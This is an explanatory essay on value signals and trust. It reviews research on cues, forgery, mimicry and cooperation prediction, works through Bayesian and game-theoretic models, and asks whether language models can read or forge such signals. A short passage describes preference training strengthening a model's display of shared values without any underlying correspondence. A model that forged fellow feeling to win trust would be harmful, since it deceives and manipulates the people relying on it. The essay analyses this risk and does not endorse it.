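# Signals of shared values, and whether AI can read or forge them

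## What value signals are and what it means to forge one

A value signal is a feature of a person's speech, appearance or conduct from which other people infer that the person shares their values or belongs to their group. Accents, jokes, allusions and band T-shirts can all be value signals. People rely on these signals, often without noticing, to decide how far to trust someone they barely know. For example, two strangers start talking at a conference. Within ten minutes they are speaking frankly about their employers, and by the end of the conversation each would vouch for the other. If asked why, they would probably say that they "clicked" and struggle to explain further. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now talk with a very large number of people, which raises the question of whether they can read and produce the same signals, and whether they deserve the trust that results.

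How quickly people reply to each other is one small signal of connection that psychologists have measured. *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022), a Dartmouth paper, describes three studies by Emma Templeton, Thalia Wheatley and their colleagues. Sixty-six participants each talked with ten different partners, then watched the recordings and rated, moment by moment, how connected they had felt. They felt more connected in conversations with faster replies, and a second study found the same pattern among close friends. The team then changed only the gaps between speakers in audio clips, and outside listeners judged the speakers to be more connected when the gaps were shorter. The usual gap is about a quarter of a second, so hardly anybody would think to mention these differences. The studies measured felt connection, which is weaker than trust.

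### Cues, signals and forgeries

Value similarity is the degree to which two parties want the same things and rank them alike. The ranking matters as much as the values themselves, because two friends who both value honesty and loyalty may still fall out when the police question them about a third friend's crime, if one ranks honesty higher and the other loyalty.

Nobody can observe value similarity directly, so people infer it from cues. A cue is any observable feature from which something else can be inferred, whether or not anyone intends it to inform. In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) gives the example of an injured deer, from whose limp a wolf can infer that it is easy prey. A signal, more narrowly, is a feature or act that exists because of its effect on those who read it. That effect need not be consciously planned. Smaldino starts from a definition in evolutionary biology, on which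 a signal evolved because of its effect on other organisms, and extends it to signals shaped by individual learning and social transmission. His human example is a student who wears a band's T-shirt in the hope of finding friends with similar tastes. The same feature can be a cue in one person and a signal in another. For example, a regional accent is a cue in a man who has never thought about it, but becomes a signal when a politician exaggerates it at rallies.

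A signal is honest if those who have the quality it indicates show the signal more often than those who lack it. Honesty in this sense describes a whole population of signallers, not anyone's sincerity, so an honest signal can still mislead in a particular case. Such signals persist mainly where interests align or where faking is too burdensome.

A forged signal is a value signal that appears without the values or membership it normally indicates. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, modelled deliberate forgery, in which a member of one social category pretends to belong to another for some benefit. His examples include an underage drinker with a fake licence and a Tutsi passing as a Hutu to survive the Rwandan genocide, so forgery in this sense is not always wrong. It also does not always require intention. *Deception as mimicry* argues that deception in general is a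 kind of mimicry, and its account is meant to cover nonhuman animals and perhaps even bacteria, which theories built around human intentions do not fit. Such a broad account lets us ask whether a chatbot's display of fellow feeling is forged without first settling whether the chatbot intends anything.

Unwarranted trust is trust beyond what the trusted party's aims and reliability justify. *Having a Sense of Humor as a Virtue* identifies two ways trust can be misplaced. The trusted person may lack the necessary competence, or may not respond to the fact that someone is depending on them. The paper cites a scene from the film *The Lives of Others* in which an official of the Stasi, the East German secret police, tells a joke mocking the party leader Erich Honecker. One listener asks for his name and identification number and has him demoted. The joke was a value signal because it revealed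 something of his attitude to the regime, and by telling it he also trusted the people at the table. That trust would have been just as unwarranted if the listener had happened to be in a good mood that day, because whether trust is warranted depends on the justification available at the time, not on luck.

### Shared values, shared membership and trustworthiness

A reader may draw different conclusions from the same signal. An allusion to a hymn might suggest that the speaker has the same priorities as the reader, grew up in the same church, or keeps promises and is competent. One of these can be true when another is false. Members of one congregation often want incompatible things. A neighbour may care about the local school exactly as you do but forget every meeting. A trader from a group you dislike may have repaid every debt for thirty years.

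Trust between fellow members also differs from trust between people with the same aims. A person who trusts a fellow member often expects to be treated favourably *as* a member, which makes sense only if the other person knows about the shared membership. But two people who both want a river cleaned up can rely on each other's efforts even if neither knows the other exists.

People conflate these inferences partly because the underlying qualities tend to occur together, so one cue can stand in for much missing information. In *Playing with Strangers*, Launay and Dunbar (2015) introduced online participants to virtual partners with whom they shared varying numbers of traits. Likeability rose linearly with the number of shared traits, and the consistent predictors were religion, ethical views and taste in music. Launay and Dunbar suggest that people probably use such traits as proxies for deeper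 information about a stranger, such as personality or social group.

Shared values also directly affect trust. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) used a survey of students at the University of Zürich to test a model in which people trust those who hold similar salient values, and this trust raises the benefits and lowers the risks they see in a technology. The model fitted attitudes to pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. However, a survey cannot show which way the causation runs. A student who already likes nuclear power may credit its managers with good values for that reason.

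*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people believe the politically like-minded are better at tasks unrelated to politics. Participants had to sort shapes by whether they were "blaps", an invented category. According to Pacific Standard's *How Political Polarization Breeds Ignorance*, they saw other players' scores and answers to political questions, then chose one player to help them. They preferred a like-minded player who sorted shapes at random to an accurate player with different politics, and a follow-up with 101 people replicated the result. The participants made this choice even though they could see the scores. When people can't check expertise, asking someone who shares their goals is fairly sensible, because that person has less reason to mislead them. The other players were algorithms with no political views, so the political agreement that swayed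 participants was a forged signal.

### Why the cues are hard to specify

Teaching an outsider to pass as a member of the group requires describing the cues, which is difficult for several reasons.

People usually cannot list the signals they respond to. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge, which he called tacit. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills such as cycling. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot explain it, and may have an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi then turns to recognition, where we read the moods in a face with only a vague idea of the signs we use. He says we have *focal* awareness of the mood, which we attend to, and only *subsidiary* awareness of the eyes and mouth, which we rely on to read it. Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier feels every part of his body and still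 cannot state the principle that keeps him up. In other cases people do not notice the signs. The psychologists Stacey Conchie and Paul Taylor, writing for the security research centre CREST, note that people routinely detect subtle signals of trustworthiness that never reach awareness, or that conscious deliberation then overrules.

Polanyi's claim is only about what the knower can tell. He accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that people can often readily observe a hidden stimulus once an experimenter has identified it. Tacit knowledge may therefore still follow a regular pattern that another person, or a machine, could find.

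Cues also matter in combination, so even a complete list of them might be of little use. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, from pictures, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking about. Suppose that half of the people who share your values swear in conversation and half quote scripture, and that the same is true of people who do not share them. Neither habit alone would help you distinguish the two groups. Now suppose that 40% of the sharers do both, but only 10% of the others do. The combination is then four times as common among sharers, but anyone who tested the habits one at a time would have discarded both. Context can similarly change how a cue is read, as the paper title *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* illustrates.

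Naming a cue can make it useless. Polanyi described how a cue can lose its meaning when the reader focuses on it alone. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word stops meaning anything, and a clue from a face looks different in isolation than it does as part of the face. Publicity can also make a cue useless. Once a newspaper has explained which turn of phrase marks a true believer, outsiders can adopt it, and insiders have to find another. The risk is greatest for covert signals, which the intended audience recognises and others miss. *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech* describes laughter as one of these. It can reveal shared information when the humour is "encrypted", so that only people with the right background get the joke. Once somebody explains the joke, people without that background can laugh at the right moment too, so laughter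 no longer sets the two groups apart.

### How far a signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the damage from forgery exact. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before seeing the signal, that a person shares your values. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears among people who share your values, divided by how often it appears among people who don't. A signal is honest if its likelihood ratio is above 1.

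Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1, and 80% of sharers and 20% of non-sharers show the signal. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The posterior odds are 4 to 1, so the probability that the person shares your values rises from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose half of the non-sharers learn to forge the signal and show it 80% of the time, as often as sharers do. The other half still show it 20% of the time, so the rate among all non-sharers becomes 50%. The likelihood ratio drops to 80/50, or 1.6, and belief reaches only about 62%. If every non-sharer can forge the signal this well, the ratio is 1 and seeing the signal doesn't change belief.

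| Non-sharers able to forge | Non-sharers showing the signal | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the signal appears | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| All | 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that as forgery spreads, the absence of the signal also becomes less informative, so readers lose a way of ruling people out.

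These beliefs are correct for a reader who knows how common forgery has become. A reader who does not know will keep multiplying by 4 and be 80% confident when 62% is right, which is about 18 percentage points of unwarranted trust.

The prior odds also matter. If only one stranger in ten shares your values, those odds are 1 to 9, and the original signal, with its ratio of 4, raises the probability that a stranger shares them to just 31%. If half of the non-sharers forge the signal, it raises the probability to 15%.

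Fearon uses another form of the same rule to find the share of mimics among those who display a signal. If β is the fraction of the population that lacks the quality and F is the fraction of those people who mimic it, the share is βF / (βF + 1 − β). If both are one half, a third of those displaying the signal are mimics. The belief that someone displaying the signal has the quality is then 67%, a little above the 62% in the table, because in Fearon's model everyone with the quality displays the signal and people without it do so only by mimicry.

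### How a language model learns from many groups

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, including books, news, forum threads, sermons and fan sites, by having it predict each next fragment of a word from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. The right continuation often depends on who is writing. In their forum threads, evangelical homeschoolers and union organisers use different words, find different things funny and take different things for granted, and a model that captures those differences predicts better. Nobody has to draw up a list of cues, because the model learns from written examples, much as medical students, in Polanyi's account, learn to recognise a disease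 by practising at the bedside because the textbook's list of symptoms is useless alone.

Developers then train the model further to respond as they want. They typically show it examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models following written guidelines, judge which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. Training on judgements favours whatever the judges approve of, and people tend to approve of those who seem to share their values. This training can therefore strengthen a model's display of shared values whether or not anything in the system corresponds to them. It is doubtful that human trust cues carry over to such a system at all.

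In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use the term "mental proof" for observable actions that certify unobservable facts about a mind, such as values and intentions. They find such proofs in settings from hiring to dating, and argue that language models can undermine them by making it easier to decide what to say or do. If a model has learned a group's cues, a person can now use it to forge in words what once took years in the group to pick up.

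## How people judge shared values from cues they cannot list

Someone who meets a stranger notices some of the available cues, combines them into an impression, infers something about the stranger and acts on it, perhaps by lending money or by leaving early. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared this process to looking through a lens made of cues. His model separates how closely a cue tracks the hidden quality being judged from how much weight the observer gives the cue. People may rely heavily on a cue that is unrelated to the quality and ignore one that tracks it well.

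People give some cues much more weight than others, and words often count for more than manner. *Smiling, Trustworthiness, and Prosocial Behavior* (Mehu, 2025) found that verbal statements had a stronger effect than smiles on whether people helped someone and how much they invested in that person. The intensity of a smile also mattered more than its type, although people are often advised to look for crow's feet to tell a real smile from a fake one.

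### Gestures that count only in combination

David DeSteno, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues tried to find the gestures that make people distrust someone. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* describes their two experiments, published in 2012. In the first, 86 students who had never met formed 43 pairs. Some pairs talked face to face for five minutes, and the others chatted online without emoticons. Each pair then played one round of a game. Both players had four tokens, and each token was worth $1 to a player who kept it but $2 to the partner if the player gave it away. Two players who gave everything would earn $8 each, while a player who gave nothing and received everything would earn $12. Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give. During the conversation, the students didn't know that a game was coming,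 so they had no reason to put on an act.

Students who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately than those who had used the chat, although the two groups were equally generous. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .05). Students in the chat could neither see nor hear each other, so the result doesn't show that gestures in particular made the difference.

In recordings of the face-to-face conversations, DeSteno's team counted twelve kinds of movement, including smiles, nods and glances away. Touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away together predicted selfish play, though none of the four was a significant predictor alone. An increase of one in a student's average count across the four gestures went with the student giving about 0.15 fewer tokens and the partner giving about 0.13 fewer. The team had expected gestures to work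 only in combination, because a single gesture is ambiguous. A man who leans back may just be getting comfortable, but if he also crosses his arms, he is more likely to want some distance.

The second experiment tested whether these gestures cause distrust. People constantly give off other cues without knowing it, so a human actor could not perform the gestures in isolation. The team instead used a humanoid robot called Nexi, which talked with each of 64 people from the Boston area for ten minutes. One experimenter in another room supplied its voice without knowing which gestures it was making, and a second controlled its arms and torso. Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times with 31 participants, and made different conversational movements with the other 33. Those who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about three quarters of a point less trustworthy, a standardised effect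 of 0.25. People who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer. They did not like it any less.

DeSteno's team took this as confirmation that the four gestures are a real signal of untrustworthiness. The experiment shows that people can read the gestures as a warning, but it cannot show that the warning is accurate, because Nexi had no selfish intentions to reveal. The only evidence for accuracy comes from the first experiment, where the team chose the four gestures after looking at the data. Twelve gestures can form 495 groups of four, so some group might well have looked predictive by luck.

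In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) looked for the same gestures in conversations among 105 students, using a coding protocol from DeSteno. The gestures predicted neither who played selfishly afterwards nor whom the other students expected to play selfishly. The two studies differ in that Manson's students talked in threes and each had to keep or give away a whole sum, which is a cruder measure than tokens. Even so, the evidence that fidgeting and crossed arms reveal a selfish partner is thin.

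### From an impression to shared values

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed in the 1990s that people often draw conclusions about someone's values from such an impression. Most of us cannot tell whether the engineers at a nuclear plant are doing their job well, so we ask the easier question of whether they seem to care about the same things we do. In this account of trust, called salient value similarity, a value is salient if it seems important in the situation at hand. For example, a parent choosing a babysitter may want someone who puts safety before fun, and not care about the babysitter's views on farm subsidies. But people sometimes rely on irrelevant values, as did the participants who took advice about "blaps" from people who shared their politics.

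Much of the research on this account concerns social trust. In a definition that InterPARES Trust reproduces, Siegrist and colleagues describe social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and public health. To measure value similarity, researchers typically ask people how far an organisation or its managers share their values, goals and opinions. They measure trust and perceived risk separately, then test how the three are related.

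The Zürich survey of attitudes to technology also helps explain why people who think a technology is very useful tend to think it is safe, even though many useful things are dangerous. When Siegrist and colleagues controlled for social trust, the link between perceived benefits and perceived risks weakened. Someone who trusts the people in charge of a pesticide may believe both their promise of better harvests and their promise of clean water.

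Researchers have applied the same idea to other kinds of trust. Yang, Brennan and Wilkinson held a focus group and studied a UK sample for *Value Similarity*, which presents similarity between the public's values and a charity's as the key to building trust in the charity. For *Social Trust and Value Similarity*, Beilmann and Lilleoja used data on 51,308 people in 29 European countries to test whether people are more trusting when they emphasise the values that prevail in their country. Their results suggest that value similarity plays some part in how trusting people are.

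Like the Zürich survey, these studies don't show whether perceiving shared values leads people to trust someone or trusting someone leads them to perceive shared values. Questions about shared values and questions about trustworthiness may also measure the same warm feeling. To test whether similarity produces trust, an experimenter has to control who appears similar to whom.

### Mirrored smiles and shared opinions

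Olszanowski, Tołopiło and Hess did this in two of the three experiments in *Smile and the World Smiles (and Trusts) With You*, published in *Emotion* in 2026. They mainly studied emotional mimicry, our tendency to copy the facial expressions we see. Facial muscles begin to do this within 300 to 400 milliseconds, according to Brincat's *A smile isn't just contagious* (2026). The team wanted to know whether copying someone's smile makes that person seem more trustworthy.

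In the first experiment, participants gave their opinions on five statements, such as one about banning smoking in public places. They then memorised the faces of four strangers and each stranger's supposed answers, which a computer had generated so that two strangers agreed with the participant and two disagreed. Participants watched short videos in which each face became happy, sad or angry, while electrodes measured the muscles that lift the corners of the mouth and lower the eyebrows. The final analysis covered 62 people.

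On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, smiling faces averaged 4.68, sad faces 3.71 and angry faces 2.86. Strangers who seemed to share the participant's opinions averaged 3.90 and the others 3.60. Participants also copied the smiles of like-minded strangers more strongly, and stronger copying went with higher trust. However, a smile raised trustworthiness by 1.40 points compared with the average of the other two expressions, and in the statistical model the participants' own facial movements accounted for only 0.11 of those points, or about 8%.

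The second experiment tested whether copying a smile causes trust. Forty-six people held their faces in positions that matched the expression on the screen or worked against it, and in a third condition they watched without instructions. Trust ratings for smiling faces were 5.10 when participants' faces matched, 4.57 when they worked against the smile and 4.85 when participants watched freely. The gap between the first two was reliable, at 0.4 standard deviations, but neither differed reliably from free viewing. Brincat reports that trust rose when participants enhanced their copying and fell when something blocked it. That overstates the result, because the experiment cannot establish which of the two artificial facial positions changed the ratings.

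There is also evidence against the broader theory that people read an emotion partly by reproducing it in their own faces. In *Restricting facial mimicry does not impair emotion recognition*, Wołoszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026) restricted participants' facial movements while they listened to emotional sounds. This did not affect how well participants recognised the emotions or how they evaluated the sounds. The experiment used sounds rather than smiles and did not involve judging trustworthiness, so it does not refute the *Emotion* study, but it does make that study's small effect from 46 people look less secure.

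The third experiment measured trust by how many points people would risk. In each round, 64 participants received six points and could send any number of them to another player. The points they sent would triple, and the other player could then return some or none. Participants sent an average of 3.31 points to smiling players, 2.70 to sad ones and 2.38 to angry ones. They sent 3.24 points to players who shared their opinions on five survey questions and 2.36 to players who did not, a difference nearly as large as that between smiling and angry players.

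The experimenters controlled who seemed to agree with whom, so this is better evidence that apparent similarity causes trust than a survey would be. The agreement was forged, since the strangers had never answered the questionnaire, and participants had no way to detect this. Similarity had a larger effect on the points people sent than on the ratings in the first experiment, but this time it did not affect how strongly they copied smiles. Olszanowski and colleagues suggest that players were concentrating on strategy and paid less attention to faces. If so, shared opinions can raise trust without mimicry.

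### Keeping company with similar people

Over the years, such choices shape whom people know. Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily. Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook reviewed research on social networks in *Birds of a Feather* (2001) and found homophily in marriages, friendships, working relationships and many other ties. Race and ethnicity divided people's networks most strongly, and age, religion and education also mattered. Sociologists distinguish sorting by social position from sorting by values and beliefs, but the two overlap because people of similar background often hold similar views.

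Preference explains only part of homophily. People befriend those they meet, and schools and workplaces have usually already grouped similar people together. Friends also influence each other. If all the guests at a dinner vote the same way, the host may have chosen them for their politics or may have invited the neighbours.

Homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves, changes how much trust a cue can justify. Most guests at a friend's party share something with the host, and so probably with you. This makes a stranger there more likely to have values like yours, even before they say anything. The same joke may therefore justify more confidence at the party than on a train.

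Homophily also makes it hard for people to learn from their mistakes. You will probably find out if you trust the wrong person, but you probably won't find out that someone you avoided would have been a good friend. Someone who distrusts everyone with a certain manner can keep doing so for life, because they never give those people a chance to prove them wrong.

### Predicting who will cooperate

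Researchers usually test the accuracy of these judgements by comparing them with behaviour, because they have no independent record of a stranger's values. The test is imperfect, since two people with the same values may behave differently when money is involved.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic experiment in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes it and combines it with later work. Ninety-nine participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. In this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player received $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received $3 and the cooperator nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a good reason to seem friendly and promise cooperation,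 but participants still predicted each other's choices better than chance.

Sparks and colleagues ran three studies and pooled them with the original study and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that a judge predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied widely between studies; the ratio was 0.90 in one new study, which is no better than chance, and 4.00 in another. The team excluded players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them and including them would have made the judges seem more accurate.

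If judges are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, a ratio of 2.19 means that they are right about 60% of the time. Suppose that two thirds of strangers cooperate. About 75% of the people such a judge expects to cooperate will do so, but so will about 57% of those the judge expects to defect. A judge who refused to deal with everyone who gave them a bad feeling would therefore turn away more cooperators than defectors.

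The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the other person helps. In one of the earlier replications, by the economist Jeannette Brosig, the few players who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the first of the new studies by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Both groups were very small.

In the study by Manson and colleagues, people predicted their partners' choices no better than chance. Students chatted in threes for ten minutes and only then learned that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. They got 109 of 206 predictions about their own partners right, when chance would have given about 108. They seem to have erred partly by projecting their own decisions onto others, since in 87% of cases they expected their partner to do what they had just done. After allowing for this, they expected *more* cooperation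 from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits, perhaps because those people were charming. In an earlier analysis of the same games, students high in these traits were less likely to cooperate with partners with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or field of study.

Outsiders did little better. Seventy people watched recordings of the conversations without knowing about the game and got 228 of 409 predictions right, where about 210 would be expected by chance. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and came entirely from viewers judging the opposite sex, a pattern nobody had predicted. Another 35 viewers who knew about the game did no better than chance. The viewers also did not agree with each other about who would cooperate, which is hard to explain if cooperators give off a signal that most people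 can read.

DeSteno's students did not know a game was coming either, yet talking face to face improved their guesses. This suggests that people can predict a partner without advance notice of a game. The length of the conversation and the size of the group may also affect accuracy. Sparks and colleagues note that their one study with no sign of accuracy had the largest groups.

Many researchers have tested how well people judge strangers they never meet. Sparks and colleagues cite several studies in which facial features or expressions predicted cooperation or honesty. In the title of one, Fetchenhauer and colleagues (2010) claim that people can identify lasting altruistic dispositions in 20 seconds. Other studies with photographs and videos have found less evidence of this ability, and predictions seem to be weaker when the judge has not met the person. In the smile experiments, the same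 faces scored almost two points higher for trustworthiness when smiling than when angry, so a judge who sees only one photograph may learn more about the person's expression at that moment than about their character.

### Why lies are harder to catch

People are even worse at deciding whether somebody is lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled many experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. The participants were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If accuracy was the same for lies and truths, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4, compared with 2.19 for predicting partners. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but there are good reasons to expect some gap.

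One reason is that catching a lie and predicting how a partner will behave require different evidence. To catch a lie, a judge has to decide whether a particular statement is false, and an honest person who fears being disbelieved may look just as nervous as a liar. To predict a partner's behavior, the judge can use anything that bears on how the person usually treats others, such as a story about a former colleague. Manson and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting defectors from detecting liars. They argue that once players can discuss the game and announce what they will do, detecting defectors becomes a matter of detecting liars.

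If that argument is right, predictions should be poor whenever players can make promises, yet Frank's participants could make them and still predicted fairly well. Promises may help because they influence what people do. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, argue that choices in the prisoner's dilemma are predictable because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to do so. Suppose two such people talk and each becomes convinced that the other will cooperate. Both will then cooperate, making both predictions correct, although neither has detected any hidden quality in the other. Belief has no such effect in lie detection, since believing a lie does not make it true.

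Sparks and colleagues found that players predicted cooperation too often, and suggest that this bias could be sensible if missing a good partner is worse than meeting a bad one. Evolution may have limited how accurate such predictions can become. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to read other people's intentions and the ability to manipulate those who try. Both abilities might improve for a very long time without either gaining an advantage.

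The ability to predict a partner's choices may not be enough to protect the people who have it. Fehr and Fischbacher found that players predicted each other's choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators.

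## Why these signals are hard for people to fake

People read value signals somewhat better than chance, which would be impossible if everyone who wanted their trust could fake the signals perfectly. A signal may be hard to fake because it burdens fakers more than honest people, expresses a feeling that people cannot produce at will, or takes years to learn. People who know the real signal may spot even a good imitation, and a faker they catch may lose the trust of everyone who hears about it.

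### Unequal costs and slow learning

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals stay honest because sending them is a burden. This depends on the burden being heavier for everyone else than for honest people. Suppose that a strict congregation trusts anyone who attends every week, and that this trust is worth 10 units. Attending is a burden of 2 units for a believer, who mostly enjoys it, and 12 for an unbeliever, who is bored and has to be careful what he says. She gains 8 by attending and he would lose 2, so only believers attend. If the burden were 8 for each of them, both would attend, and the congregation could not tell from attendance who believed.

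This protection depends on how much a faker can gain. If members start lending each other money and their trust becomes worth 15, the unbeliever gains 3 by sitting through the sermons. A signal that is good enough for deciding who can borrow a ladder may be useless for deciding who can borrow a large sum of money.

Learned signals also take more effort for outsiders to acquire. A woman who grew up in Glasgow picked up the accent without trying, along with the local jokes and a sense of which football questions are really about religion. An outsider would need months of practice to sound half as convincing, unless a tool such as a language model helped. An intelligence service might put in those months, but a man who only wants a lower taxi fare will not. However, learned signals are more reliable evidence of where people have been than of what they now want, since someone who has rejected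 everything her neighbours believe will still have their accent.

### Frank's model of conscience

Some signals are hard to fake because people do not produce them on purpose. Robert Frank, the economist who later ran the 1993 experiment on predicting cooperation, built a theory of trust on such signals. His first example in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) is blushing. A blush can embarrass people by exposing a lie, but people who are known to blush have an advantage when others need to trust them. Suppose two friends could make money by opening a shop together, but either could steal from the till unseen. Each would be better off being someone who would feel too guilty to steal, as long as the other could tell.

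In this theory, emotions commit people to acts that will later look unattractive. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's 1988 book, that guilt stops people from cheating even when it would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats even at a loss to themselves. Others who can predict these emotions will offer partnerships to people prone to guilt and leave alone those prone to anger.

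Frank's model shows when such a conscience can survive among people who lack one. Pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperators never cheat, even when nobody could punish them, and defectors always do. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0.

If the two types look alike, pairs form at random. If p is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator earns 4p on average and a defector earns 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2. Defectors always earn 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone could tell the types apart without effort, cooperators would pair with each other and earn 4. Defectors would be left to pair with each other, earn 2, and die out.

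Suppose that cooperators can tell the types apart, but that looking closely enough lowers their payoff by 1. A cooperator who looks closely finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who accepts the first partner they meet earns 4p on average, where p is the share of cooperators in the population. The two payoffs are equal when p is 75%. Below that level, cooperators look closely, earn 3 against the defectors' 2, and become more common. Above it, they stop checking, so defectors can exploit them again, earn more than 5, and become more common. The population therefore stays around 75% cooperators, and some defectors always remain.

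If scrutiny costs c, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/4. Halving the cost from 1 to 0.5 raises the share to 87.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowers the share to 62.5%. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* likewise concludes from Frank's work that a society will have more defectors the more it costs to judge character. Once scrutiny costs more than 2, even careful cooperators earn less than defectors do among themselves, and cooperation collapses. The share of cooperators also rises when cheats do more damage. If scrutiny costs 1 and a victim loses 4 instead of earning nothing, cooperators keep scrutinising until they make up 87.5% of the population. This fits an argument of Frank's that *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports, that the ability to scrutinise others should evolve further where meeting a cheat does more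 harm.

Scrutiny never fails in this simple version, but real judges are right only about 60% of the time. If half the population were cooperators, a cooperator who dealt only with people approved by such a judge would meet other cooperators 60% of the time instead of 50%. Average earnings would rise from 2 to 2.4, and that gain of 0.4 doesn't cover scrutiny's cost of 1. Scrutiny this inaccurate is worthwhile only if it takes almost no effort, as with a first impression.

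A more serious objection is that Frank's model leaves out forgers. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, compares the model with an old idea in biology. William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark, the ability to recognise that mark in others, and a tendency to help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins made the mark a green beard. A "falsebeard" mutant keeps the beard and still receives help, but gives none. Frank's model contains cooperators who look honest and defectors who look dishonest, but no defectors who look honest. Koliofotis points out that such defectors would drive cooperators to extinction, and that the model excludes them without justification.

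Koliofotis finds a reason elsewhere in Frank's work. If guilt causes both the blush and the reluctance to cheat, a mutation that removed the guilt would remove the blush too. A forger would have to produce the same blush some other way. This "red-beard" explanation is plausible for signals that share a cause with honest behaviour, but Koliofotis accepts that researchers still need to find out which signals these are. An emotion can show itself in several ways, and different emotions can produce the same expression.

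Collins doubts that emotions are so hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Perhaps cheats are rare because they gain little by faking emotions, but then it is odd that people trust emotional signals so much. Or perhaps people usually catch cheats in the end, in which case reputation keeps people honest and the signals matter less than Frank thought.

Frank also holds his theory to a demanding rule, which he restates in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). Economists may credit people with tastes beyond self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hold people back in a competitive environment. This rule makes it important that selfish players in the experiments still earned more than conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher, to whom Frank is replying, concluded that evolution would favour the selfish. Laboratory earnings may be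 misleading because people outside the laboratory can usually refuse a partner they distrust, but someone still has to show that refusing partners lets cooperators catch up in earnings.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) defends part of the theory by arguing that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and holds back only for fear of cooperating alone. The example above becomes an assurance game if cheating a cooperator yields 3 instead of 6. A warm manner then only has to convince the other player that you expect to cooperate, and you have no reason to mislead them about that.

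### The secret handshake

When people would cooperate if they were sure others would too, even a signal that requires no sacrifice can work. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed how such a signal could get a population out of a bad habit. Imagine hunters who each choose between stag and hare. Two who hunt stag together earn 4 each, anyone who hunts hare earns 2, and anyone who hunts stag alone earns 0, so if everyone hunts hare, no one gains by switching alone. Then a few mutants appear who greet others with a secret handshake and hunt stag only with those who return it. They earn 4 with each other and 2 with ordinary hunters, who always earn 2, so the mutants spread until the whole population hunts stag.

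Nobody has a reason to forge this handshake, since a hunter who gave it and then went after hare would earn 2 instead of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, people do have a reason to forge it. Suppose handshakers cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, using the payoffs from Frank's model. A forger who gives the handshake and then defects earns 6 from each honest handshaker, who gets 0. Forgers earn 2 more than honest handshakers whenever they meet someone who gives the handshake, and the same otherwise, so their share of those who give it keeps growing. Once that share passes one half, honest handshakers earn less than people who don't give the handshake, and it stops working as a signal.

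When people can gain by cheating, a signal that takes no effort to send is reliable only while it is secret. This may be one reason slang changes so quickly among people with something to hide, such as drug dealers.

### Covert signals and encrypted jokes

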